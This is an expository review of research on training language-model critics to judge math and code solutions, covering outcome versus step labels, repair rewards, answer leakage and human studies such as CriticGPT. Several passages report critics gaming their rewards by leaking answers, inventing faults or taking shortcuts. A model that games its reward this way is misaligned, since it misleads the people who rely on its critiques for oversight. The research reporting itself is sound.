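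Suppose a solution goes wrong at step 2 and ends with a wrong answer. One critique finds the error at step 2, while another approves step 2 and objects to a sound calculation in step 5. Both earn the full reward because both conclude that the answer is wrong. Training favours the better critique only if misjudging steps leads to more wrong verdicts over many solutions, for example when a critic finds imaginary faults in a correct one.

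The idea came from the fact that untrained models can already find wrong steps when they judge a solution. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to compute 0 raised to the power 5^6431564. The generator applies the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and answers 1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, asked to judge the solution, identifies the error, which is that 0 is the base here and not the exponent. It marks the paragraph containing the rule and the next one wrong. Training only has to make such checks more frequent and more accurate.

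For mathematics, Fan and colleagues made a single pass over 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set. With batches of 32, this gave 100 updates. StepWiser's critic received 800 updates, each on a much larger batch.

### A lower bound on what the reasoning must contain

Fan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the critic's reasoning must contain information about the steps. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The argument uses three quantities:

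- **Initial uncertainty**: how uncertain the outcome still is when the model has read the problem and solution but has written nothing.
- **Error term**: the most uncertainty that a verdict can leave if it is wrong with probability e. It equals −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).
- **Residual**: how uncertain the outcome would still be to someone who also knew the true label of every step.

The result is:

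information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty − error term − residual

Suppose the initial uncertainty is 0.9 bits, the critic's final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and the residual is 0.2 bits. The critic bases its verdict on what it took in while reading and what it then wrote, so the two together contain at least as much information about the outcome as the verdict does. By Fano's inequality, a yes-or-no verdict with a 10% error rate leaves at most 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The written reasoning must therefore have supplied at least 0.9 − 0.469 = 0.431 bits about the outcome.

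Some of those 0.431 bits might be unrelated to the steps, but at most 0.2 bits can be, because knowing all the true step labels would leave only 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. At least 0.231 bits must therefore be information about which steps are right.

The guarantee depends heavily on the error rate. It rises to 0.414 bits with 5% errors, but with 20% errors the error term alone is 0.722 bits, and the formula guarantees nothing.

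The residual can also be large. In ProcessBench, about half the solutions in each set have a wrong final answer, and the published counts show how many of the solutions with a right answer contain a wrong step. On GSM8K, knowing only whether a solution contains a wrong step leaves about 0.11 bits of uncertainty about whether its final answer is right. On Omni-MATH, where 259 of the 759 flawed solutions still reach the right answer, it leaves about 0.70 bits. Knowing exactly which steps are wrong would lower these figures by an unknown amount. If it lowered the Omni-MATH figure only slightly, a critic that is wrong 10% of the time would have no guarantee there, even starting from a full bit of uncertainty.

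Even a positive bound doesn't prove that the critic's step labels are right, because the formula includes only the reasoning text, not the labels. The amount of information is also small compared with the log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, needed to pick out one wrong step from ten equally likely ones.

The bound also does not show that the critic checked any steps. In the ProcessBench example about cos 568°, a critic could ignore the solution, work out that n is 152, and reject the generator's answer of 28. This critique would still carry information about the steps in the mathematical sense, because a wrong answer means that at least one step is wrong. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether training improves the printed labels.

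### Results on ProcessBench

Fan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B. The instruct version answers fairly directly, and the thinking version reasons at length first.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, untrained | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Instruct, after TIPS | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Thinking, untrained | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
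| Thinking, after TIPS | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

The trained instruct model scored about the same as the 32B version of GenPRM, which is eight times as large and was trained on critiques filtered with rollout labels. The trained thinking model scored higher than every other trained critic in the comparison. Both also improved on the olympiad-level sets, although all the training problems came from MATH.

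Part of the thinking model's gain probably doesn't come from better reasoning. Before training, it did worst on GSM8K, the easiest set, though a model that can solve competition problems shouldn't struggle to check grade-school arithmetic. It may have applied a different standard of correctness or failed to give its answer in the required form. Fan and colleagues don't report how many outputs were unusable, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point gain came from fixing these faults.

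The benefit was also much smaller when the critics chose among eight solutions to a problem. Over five test sets, the untrained thinking model chose correctly 72.8% of the time and the trained one 73.3%. Training improved the instruct model from 71.6% to 72.8%. Simple majority voting got 67.8%, and a perfect chooser would have got 78.1%. As with StepWiser, training made the critics much better at locating errors but only slightly better at a practical task.

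Two annotators with doctoral-level training also read the trained instruct model's critiques of 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47 cases and also explained it correctly in 38 of those, or about four in five. The annotators did not read critiques by the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training improved the explanations.

### Why the critic has to write before it judges

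TIPS barely helped the instruct model when Fan and colleagues had the model print its labels without reasoning first. The model's ProcessBench score rose only 0.7 points, from 47.5. Its accuracy on the final answer, the only thing they rewarded, fell by 5.6 points, but it rose by 17.6 points when the model reasoned first.

They conclude that training on the final verdict improves the step labels because the model writes out its reasoning. The evidence fits that, but the model without reasoning also had very little variety in its output. It wrote about 48 tokens per solution, compared with about 1,800, and its choice of tokens was almost fixed. Most groups of its samples would then have agreed on the verdict and received the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. The experiment shows that the method fails without written reasoning, but not whether the failure comes from losing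 the step-by-step checks, losing variety, or both.

StepWiser's 7B critic did learn to give verdicts with no accompanying text when its reward depended on step labels. This makes sense if the critic can learn about a step directly from a step label, but can learn about it from an outcome label only through text that links the steps to the outcome.

### Whether better problem-solving explains the gains

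A critic could judge a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers, so reinforcement learning might have made the models better at locating errors just by making them better at mathematics. To test this, Fan and colleagues had the models solve problems from two 2026 competitions, AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with four attempts per problem. They also trained a separate copy of the instruct model to solve problems, rewarding it for correct final answers.

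| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B instruct | 53.3% | 36.4% | 63.8 |
| After training to solve problems | 55.8% | 33.3% | 62.8 |
| After TIPS | 53.3% | 31.8% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B thinking | 80.0% | 53.0% | 60.3 |
| After TIPS | 80.8% | 54.6% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B thinking | 86.7% | 74.2% | 80.3 |

TIPS hardly changed how well the models solved problems. The thinking model's gain on AIME was one more correct attempt out of 120, and the instruct model got slightly worse on HMMT. So better problem-solving can't explain the gains of 14 and 25 points on ProcessBench.

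The copy trained to solve problems barely got better at solving them. Its result shows that some extra reinforcement learning on mathematics isn't enough to make a better critic, but it doesn't show what a large improvement in problem-solving would do. Other rows suggest that a large improvement would help. The 30B thinking model, with no training as a critic, scored 20 points higher on ProcessBench than the untrained 4B one. GooseReason-4B-Instruct, another model without TIPS training, solved 62.5% of the AIME problems and scored 72.7 on ProcessBench, well above the untrained Qwen3 instruct model.

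The results also don't show how the trained critics reach their verdicts. TIPS may have taught them to inspect steps more carefully, or to use their existing ability to solve the problem and then look for where the solution departs from their answer. Either would raise the ProcessBench score without raising the AIME score. The difference would matter most on problems too hard for the critic to solve.

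### Smaller gains on agent tasks

Fan and colleagues also trained critics on 2,905 records of agents using tools to answer questions or serve customers. They tested these critics on AgentProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in such a record.

| Critic | Untrained | After TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B instruct | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B thinking | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B thinking | 41.5% | 46.0% |

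The average improved for all three models, so the effect isn't limited to mathematics. But the gains are much smaller, and the 8B model's average includes both a rise of 17.2 points on one of the four sets and a fall of 3.2 on another.

Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, even though nothing it did was clearly wrong. It can also succeed after several pointless actions. This corresponds to a large residual in their bound, so learning to predict the outcome teaches the critic less about the steps. OS-Oracle, the critic for computer actions, avoids outcome labels for a similar reason.

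### Step labels against outcome labels

Xiong and colleagues favour step labels because StepWiser scored 61.9 on ProcessBench and RL Tango's critic only 43.9.

Neither approach needs human annotators. StepWiser also gets its step labels from final answers, through rollouts. The practical choice is whether to use computation to find out how each step affects the chance of success, or to give the critic only the outcome and rely on training to teach it to judge the steps.

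Other differences between the two critics could also have contributed to the 18-point gap. They are the same size and come from the same model family, but StepWiser's began as an instruction-tuned model and RL Tango's as a base model. They also trained on different problems. RL Tango's critic learned from a generator that kept changing, while StepWiser's used a fixed set of balanced tasks. RL Tango's critic received at most about 140 updates, counting its warm-up, compared with 800 for StepWiser's. The labelling rule matters too, since StepWiser's critic scored only 53.8 under the any-success rule.

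TIPS shows that outcome labels can produce a much better critic than RL Tango's, but its scores also can't show whether outcome labels work better than step labels, because it started from stronger models. Even untrained, Qwen3-4B instruct scores higher than StepWiser. Step labels look better when the methods are compared by improvement. StepWiser scored about 29 points higher than untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scores 32.6, while TIPS added 14 points to one Qwen3 model and 25 to the other. This comparison is only suggestive, because a weaker starting model has more room to improve.

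The strength of the starting model could reconcile the two sides. Perhaps outcome labels are enough for a model that already checks steps carefully, while other models need step labels to learn to do so. An experiment by Fan and colleagues supports the first half of this explanation. They applied TIPS to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model StepWiser was built on, and to a similar model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Both became more accurate at judging final answers. The second model's ProcessBench score rose with this accuracy and then held steady, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's peaked early and then declined.

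Fan and colleagues suspect that the weaker model found a shortcut, learning to tell when a solution was wrong overall while its judgements of individual steps remained incomplete or poorly supported. They suggest stopping the training when accuracy on final answers levels off and the critiques start getting shorter. Developers can follow that rule without step labels, but they would need some to confirm that it worked.

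The second half of the explanation is untested. No one has trained the Qwen3 models with step labels on the same 3,200 solutions, so step labels might have raised their scores further. Fan and colleagues did train one scalar scorer from Qwen3-4B instruct on rollout labels, and it reached 61.7. But it wrote no reasoning, so its low score could come from the missing reasoning as easily as from the labels.

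### Comparisons that change only the reward

The closest matched comparison in mathematics comes from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 35B critic to judge proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. One run rewarded only the verdict on the whole proof. The other also rewarded the critique for agreeing with an expert's analysis, including where the expert had found errors, with a second model judging the agreement.

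| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

Rewarding only the verdict produced about two-thirds of the improvement, and rewarding the reasons as well added the rest. The test had only 94 proofs, so a difference of 2.6 points could easily be chance. It also checked only whether the verdict was right, not whether the critic had found the actual error. This matters because when Kong and colleagues tested eleven general models and required the reasons to be right too, accuracy on invalid proofs dropped by 12.3 points on average.

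*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes the same weakness in training. Its verifier gives each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. When the reward depended only on that score, the verifier could receive the full reward on a flawed proof even if the faults it reported didn't exist. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Because the second model's ratings were used both to train the verifier and to measure the improvement, the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that this model rates highly, rather than better ones. Still, critiques can evidently improve or worsen without changing how often their verdicts are right.

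Two comparisons outside mathematics also favour the more detailed reward. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between two responses. Rewarding only the choice made the models' reasons less like those people gave. When the reward also depended on the reasons, the models recovered 37% of the human reasons instead of 25%, and chose better by 3 and 7 points on two test sets. *SEVA* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward for a model that checks factual claims against sources, keeping every other GRPO setting the same. A yes-or-no reward left the score below 65, no better than fine-tuning alone, while a more detailed process reward raised it to 69.0. The yes-or-no reward gave the model almost nothing to learn from there, which is a different failure from the shortcut in TIPS.

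These comparisons suggest that rewarding only the verdict can produce good verdicts while leaving the reasons less reliable. None of them tests outcome labels against step labels for locating the first error in a solution.

### An experiment that could decide

PRM800K would suit a direct test because its solutions have both human step labels and final answers that a program can check. Researchers could train three critics from the same model on the same solutions, using the TIPS format (reasoning, step labels and a final label), and vary only the reward. The first critic would be rewarded for a correct final label, the second for locating the first error, and the third for the share of step labels it got right. All three would write the same number of critiques, and the data would contain equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. Using human labels would avoid the errors of rollout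 labelling, and a further run with rollout labels could measure how much those errors harm the critics.

The researchers would need to repeat this with at least two starting models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its counterpart trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. If the strength of the starting model explains the dispute, step labels should help the first model a great deal and the second very little. If the labels help both equally, Xiong and colleagues' conclusion also holds for stronger models. Testing the models throughout training would show whether the early peak in the Qwen2.5 results appears only with outcome labels.

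The most informative test solutions would reach the right answer through a wrong step. A critic that solves the problem and compares answers has no basis for rejecting them, but one that has learned to check steps should find the error. The researchers could also remove the final answer from some solutions so that the critic can't compare it with its own. Experts would still need to read a sample of the critiques, because a critic can locate an error correctly but explain it wrongly.

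## Rewarding critiques that help a model or a person correct errors

A critic can be rewarded for correctly judging that a step is wrong even if its critique doesn't help the generator fix it. Some researchers therefore judge a critique by how well it helps its reader correct or notice errors. In training, the reader is usually a generator that revises its solution, and the critic gets a higher reward when the revised answer is right. In other experiments, the readers are people, and the researchers measure whether critiques help them notice errors.

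Training a critic on critiques with correct verdicts may not be enough to make it help a model correct errors. *RefCritic* tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 such critiques. On AIME 2025 problems, the critic's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the generator's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. With a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, while accuracy after revision fell from 52.1% to 51.4%. *RefCritic* reports that the critiques often pointed to an error but gave only vague advice on correcting it.

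The first result is less surprising given that the Qwen generator solved only 14.4% of these problems unaided. If the same share of the test solutions were correct, a critic that rejected every solution would have been right about 86% of the time.

### From verdicts to corrected answers

Suppose a generator solves 70 of 100 problems. A critic flags 20 of the 30 wrong solutions and 7 of the 70 right ones, and the generator revises only those 27. It repairs half of the flagged wrong solutions, which is 10, and spoils 2 of the flagged right ones. Its accuracy becomes 78%:

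accuracy after revision = accuracy before + share repaired − share spoiled = 70% + 10% − 2%

The critic's verdicts were right on 83 solutions. With perfect verdicts and the same repair rate, the generator would repair 15 solutions and spoil none, reaching 85% accuracy. If the critic flagged every solution and the generator spoiled correct ones at the same rate as before, the generator would still repair 15 but spoil 20, ending at 65%.

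The net gain in accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers a critic spoiled. A critic that led to 25 repairs and 17 spoiled answers would also raise accuracy to 78%, but its advice would be much riskier to follow on any one problem. Researchers therefore need to report repairs and spoiled answers separately, and not all do.

### RefCritic's two-part reward

After fine-tuning, the developers of RefCritic trained the critic with GRPO and this reward:

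reward = verdict reward + λ × repair reward

The verdict reward is 1 if the critic correctly labels the solution's final answer as right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. The repair reward applies only when the solution is wrong and the critic labels it wrong. The generator then writes eight revisions, and the repair reward is the share that reach the right answer. The number λ sets the weight of the repair reward.

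With λ = 1, a critique that correctly rejects a solution receives a reward of 1.75 if six of the eight revisions based on it succeed, and 1.125 if only one does. A critique that correctly approves a solution receives 1, and any critique with a wrong verdict receives 0.

This reward makes a critic somewhat more likely to reject a solution. Suppose the critic estimates a probability q that a solution is wrong and expects a share r of revisions to wrong solutions to succeed. Rejecting the solution earns q(1 + r) on average and approving it earns 1 − q, so rejecting has the higher expected reward when q is above 1/(2 + r). Without the repair reward, the threshold is 50%. If half the revisions succeed, it falls to 40%. A critic that rejects a correct solution also gets the same reward whether or not the generator then makes the answer wrong.

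Generating revisions takes a lot of compute. Each update used 128 solutions with eight critiques each, so eight revisions per critique would mean 8,192 revisions per update. The developers therefore trained for 600 updates with λ = 0, then for 300 with λ = 1. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one round of critique and revision, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as both the generator and the critic's base model.

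| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then rewarded for verdicts | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then rewarded for verdicts again | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Instead, rewarded for verdicts and repairs | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the reward for the final stage. Rewarding repairs added between 1.3 and 2.1 points. Most of the improvement over using no critic, between 5 and 8 points, came without that reward. So rewarding verdicts alone can produce useful critiques, even though fine-tuning on critiques with correct verdicts did not.

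The repair reward did even less for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. During the final stage of training, accuracy after revision rose from 55.1% to 56.3% on AIME 2025, fell from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME 2024, and barely changed on OlympiadBench. A generator that reasons well may need only a signal that its answer is wrong. *RefCritic* does not give separate figures for wrong answers repaired and correct answers spoiled.

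The critics also became better at locating errors, although the rewards used no step labels. To measure this, another model extracted the first step that the critic had called wrong in each critique. The Qwen critic scored 68.0 on ProcessBench, up from 49.7 for the untrained model, and the distilled critic scored 77.1, up from 68.8. Fan and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ProcessBench score eventually fell under an outcome reward. The larger Qwen2.5 model may have avoided this decline because of its size, its initial fine-tuning or the repair reward.

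Some of the benefit extended to code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the distilled model's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.1% with the trained critic, compared with 52.4% when the untrained model critiqued its own programs. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only from 58.7% to 59.3%.

### Why rewarding revision alone can weaken verdicts

If the aim is a right answer after revision, it seems natural to reward only that. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that this often produces a poor judge. They tried three rewards on GSM8K with critics and generators based on Qwen2.5-3B:

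- **Final correctness.** The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- **Change.** It earns the revised answer's correctness minus the original's, so a repair earns 1 and a spoiled answer −1.
- **Correction.** It earns 1 for a repair, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

With the first two rewards, critics became too cautious. The generator changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but its rate of correcting wrong answers hardly improved. For any one solution, the two rewards differ by a fixed amount, so a method such as GRPO, which compares critiques of the same solution, computes the same advantages with either reward.

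The correction reward made critics too aggressive. The generator repaired more answers, but the critic did not learn to protect correct ones. Part of the explanation is that, with the repair and spoiling rates from the 100-problem example, rejecting a solution has a higher expected value than accepting it under the correction reward once the critic thinks there is a 10% chance that the solution is wrong. Under the final-correctness reward, that threshold is about 36%.

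Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right solutions or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind. A revision reward is only loosely tied to whether the critic's verdict is correct. In the 100-problem example, the critic wrongly flags seven right solutions, but five of them remain right after revision, so it gets full reward for final correctness on those five. It correctly flags 20 wrong solutions, but ten of them remain wrong after revision, so it gets no reward for those ten.

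Xi, Huang and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns 1 for a correct verdict on the solution and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model it started as. The second stage maximises:

correctness after revision + β₁ × verdict reward − β₂ × drift from the first-stage critic

Here β₁ and β₂ are weights. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so the balance between the two rewards is unclear. Each stage lasted 500 updates. The reinforcement learning method, RLOO, is similar to GRPO.

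The critics first imitated 6,000 critiques from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with no stronger model involved. The generators learned to revise from 12,000 examples and then stayed fixed. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model for both, the results were:

| Critic | MATH, solved after revision | MATH, verdicts right | GSM8K, solved after revision | GSM8K, verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
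| Fine-tuned only | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| Rewarded for revision alone, with GRPO | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

The 3B model improved similarly, from 36.9% on MATH without a critic to 48.6% with the full method. During training on GSM8K, more wrong answers were corrected and fewer correct answers were made wrong. Xi, Huang and colleagues show these changes only as curves and do not give either rate for the finished critics.

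Tests that removed parts of the method when training the 3B critic support the explanation more directly. After the first stage, 68.2% of the critic's verdicts were right on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. This fell to 61.6% when the second stage rewarded only revision and had no drift penalty. With the verdict reward and drift penalty restored, it was 69.9%. On MATH, the corresponding figures were 78.7%, 77.7% and 82.8%. Skipping the first stage but keeping the verdict reward in the second did less harm, lowering accuracy after revision on MATH from 48.6% to 47.6%. Rewarding correct verdicts throughout seems to matter more than the order of the stages.

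A critic can also be better at giving advice than at judging solutions. To test the advice separately, Xi, Huang and colleagues used an answer key to decide which solutions needed revision. Their critics still led to more right answers than the other critics did, which suggests that learning to judge had also improved their advice.

The method can also be used on tasks without right and wrong answers. In a test on news summaries, a separate model scored each summary before and after revision, and the critic was rewarded for predicting the first score. The average score rose from 19.69 to 20.81 with the trained critic, and to 19.94 with an untrained one. The same model supplied both the reward and the test scores, so part of the gain may reflect its scoring biases.

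### Programs as a test of critiques

Code suits this approach because a program can run each revision against tests. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.

In the first stage, they had the model write critiques with hints taken from running the program, such as a failed test with its expected and actual outputs, then fine-tuned the critic on these critiques without the hints. In the second stage, they used GRPO on 18,820 competitive programming problems. For each program, the critic wrote eight critiques and the generator made one revision from each. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for the verdict.

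The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. It gives repaired and spoiled programs as percentages of all programs, so they add up as in the 100-problem example.

| Generator and critic | Solved | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no critic | 7.88 | – | – |
| With the untrained Qwen critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| With the fine-tuned critic | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
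| With GPT-4o as critic | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| With CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| With CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, no critic | 20.61 | – | – |
| With the untrained Qwen critic | 20.24 | 3.52 | 3.88 |
| With GPT-4o as critic | 20.97 | 2.30 | 1.94 |
| With CTRL | 23.03 | 4.97 | 2.55 |

When the Qwen generator revised its programs using the fine-tuned critic's feedback, it broke 38% of the correct ones (3.03 of every 7.88). With CTRL, which adds reinforcement learning, it broke 11%. It also fixed more of the wrong programs, though still only about 5% in one round. CTRL does better than GPT-4o as a critic of Qwen's programs only because its feedback leads Qwen to break fewer correct ones.

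CTRL's results agree only partly with those of Xi, Huang and colleagues. Its verdicts hardly improved during reinforcement learning, with the average of its F1 scores on passing and failing programs rising from 68.6 to 69.1, but its advice became much safer and somewhat more helpful. Wrong programs vastly outnumber right ones on CodeContests, whereas the 3B generator solved about two-thirds of GSM8K unaided. A critic gains little reward from caution when most programs are wrong, so the balance of right and wrong solutions may determine which habit a revision reward encourages.

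*Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to solve a problem, critique its solution and correct it. A critique's reward is the share of its corrections that are right, minus 1 if hand-written rules detect an invented error. After reinforcement learning, correction raised the accuracy of their Qwen2.5-7B model on mathematics problems from 71.3% to 76.6%. It turned 11.7% of all answers from wrong to right and 6.4% from right to wrong, compared with 4.4% and 5.7% before reinforcement learning. The improvement therefore came entirely from fixing more wrong answers, and the penalty did not stop correction from spoiling right ones.

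### When the critique gives away the answer

A critic can earn a repair reward by solving the problem itself and writing the answer into its critique. Because of this answer leakage, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's repair results partly measured its own ability to solve the problems, so Yang and colleagues reported them separately from DeepCritic's.

Rewarding a critic for successful revisions encourages it to leak the answer. In the ProcessBench problem about cos 568°, the generator wrongly treats cos θ and cos(180° − θ) as equal and answers 28. One critique might explain that the two have opposite signs, while another states only that n should be 152. Suppose five of eight revisions succeed after the explanation and all eight succeed after the answer. RefCritic's reward would then be 1.625 for the first critique and 2 for the second. If GRPO compared only these two critiques, it would make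 the critic less likely to give the explanation.

RefCritic removed critiques from its fine-tuning data if they risked giving away solutions. Its prompt also tells the critic not to solve the problem and ends, "Do not expose any answer!" Xie and colleagues likewise tell their critic not to provide direct solutions. These instructions are a weak safeguard, because a critic can earn reward by giving away the answer and neither reward penalises it for doing so. Neither paper reports how often its trained critic gives answers away.

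Advice is also hard to separate from a solution. One of CTRL's sample critiques is of a program that has to decide whether clues about equal and unequal neighbours in a circle of numbers can all be true. The critic recommends a different method, explains how to group the equal numbers, and says what to check at the end. Although the critic writes no code, it leaves the generator little to work out.

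Another sample shows how such advice can go wrong. The task is to count the substrings with at most k zeros or at most k ones. The generator correctly counts the substrings that meet each condition but then adds the two totals, so it counts those that meet both conditions twice. The critic notices the overlap but also wrongly says that the program skips some substrings. It recommends checking every substring, which is slow on long strings, when the generator only had to subtract the double count. On LiveCodeBench, the source of this problem, the share of programs that timed out rose from 10.5% without a critic to 16.6% with CTRL, though the share of problems solved also rose. One sample is not enough to establish that such advice caused the increase in timeouts.

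Leakage may not matter to a developer who just wants more right answers, but it is a serious problem for one who hopes the critic can supervise work it could not do itself, because the gain would disappear on problems the critic cannot solve. To test for leakage, researchers could search critiques for the final answer, delete it, and measure the gain again. They could also have the critic solve the problems itself, as Fan and colleagues did, or give the generator only the critic's answer and see how much of the gain remains.

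Part of the gain after a critique can also come from giving the model a second attempt. Xi, Huang and colleagues had a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer questions from TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance, and it got 21.6% right. A critic trained only by imitation gave the right verdict on 24.4% of its answers, yet accuracy after revision rose to 29.8%. Their full method raised verdict accuracy to 51.1%, but accuracy after revision rose only to 30.4%, so most of the improvement probably came from the second attempt.

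Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had already tested this on summaries. They compared the revisions a model wrote after reading a critique with those it wrote without one. Critiques helped only when the model generated several and picked the one it rated most helpful. Writing several revisions without critiques and picking the best seemed to work at least as well.

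Some evidence suggests that, in mathematics, spending computation on critiques works better than spending it on fresh attempts. Xi, Huang and colleagues trained a 7B generator directly with reinforcement learning. It solved 56.8% of MATH problems when they sampled 12 answers to each and took the most common one. Their method solved 58.4% with one answer, one critique and one revision. A generator trained to revise its own answers without a separate critic solved 56.5%.

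### When people read the critiques

Critiques could help people supervise models whose work they lack the time or knowledge to check alone, but people can also believe false objections. The main early experiments, from OpenAI, examined both possibilities.

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned models on human critiques of summaries that each covered one topic in a longer text. They then asked people to list as many flaws as they could in three kinds of summary: those written by the model, those written honestly by people, and those in which people had deliberately hidden a flaw. For each kind, some readers worked alone and others saw eight critiques from the model.

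Readers with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They objected to 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Readers could have objected more because they accepted false critiques, so the deliberately flawed summaries are a useful check. Readers found the hidden flaw in those summaries 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

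The writers of those summaries judged 71% of objections valid when readers had help and 73% when they did not. But readers with help made more objections overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The benefit may also have been larger than on other tasks. The texts were long and readers were told to read only as much as they needed, so they could use the model's critiques to find passages they would have skipped.

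In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and then rate several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Because the contractors already knew about the bug when they rated the critiques, the reward does not directly measure whether a critique helps a reader who doesn't.

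The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues explain that the reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know the libraries involved.

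They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly without code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some reviewers may have believed a weak objection. Even so, CriticGPT clearly found errors that the first contractor had missed.

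CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more bugs and raised more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and adding an adjustable bonus for each passage a critique commented on. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, they wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT. The researchers did not measure how many correct programs people rejected after reading the critiques.

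*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged the output of an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving such people meaningful help is difficult. Readers of a critic that is usually right are in a similar position, because they have good reason to trust it in general but must notice when it is wrong.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study in which four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are similar, but the new ratings vary much less. With one paper and four readers, this could be due to chance. It would also be expected if a detailed critique steers readers' judgments by influencing which issues they consider. One participant who consulted the manuscript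 warned that the critique might be biased.

### Critics of stronger generators

These methods would be most valuable if a critic could improve the work of a generator more capable than itself. As the generator improves, however, it has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. In the 100-problem example, the generator repairs a third of its wrong answers and spoils one in 35 of its right ones. At those rates, critiques would spoil more answers than they repaired once the generator was right more than about 92% of the time. In practice that threshold could be lower, because a strong generator's remaining errors are probably harder to find.

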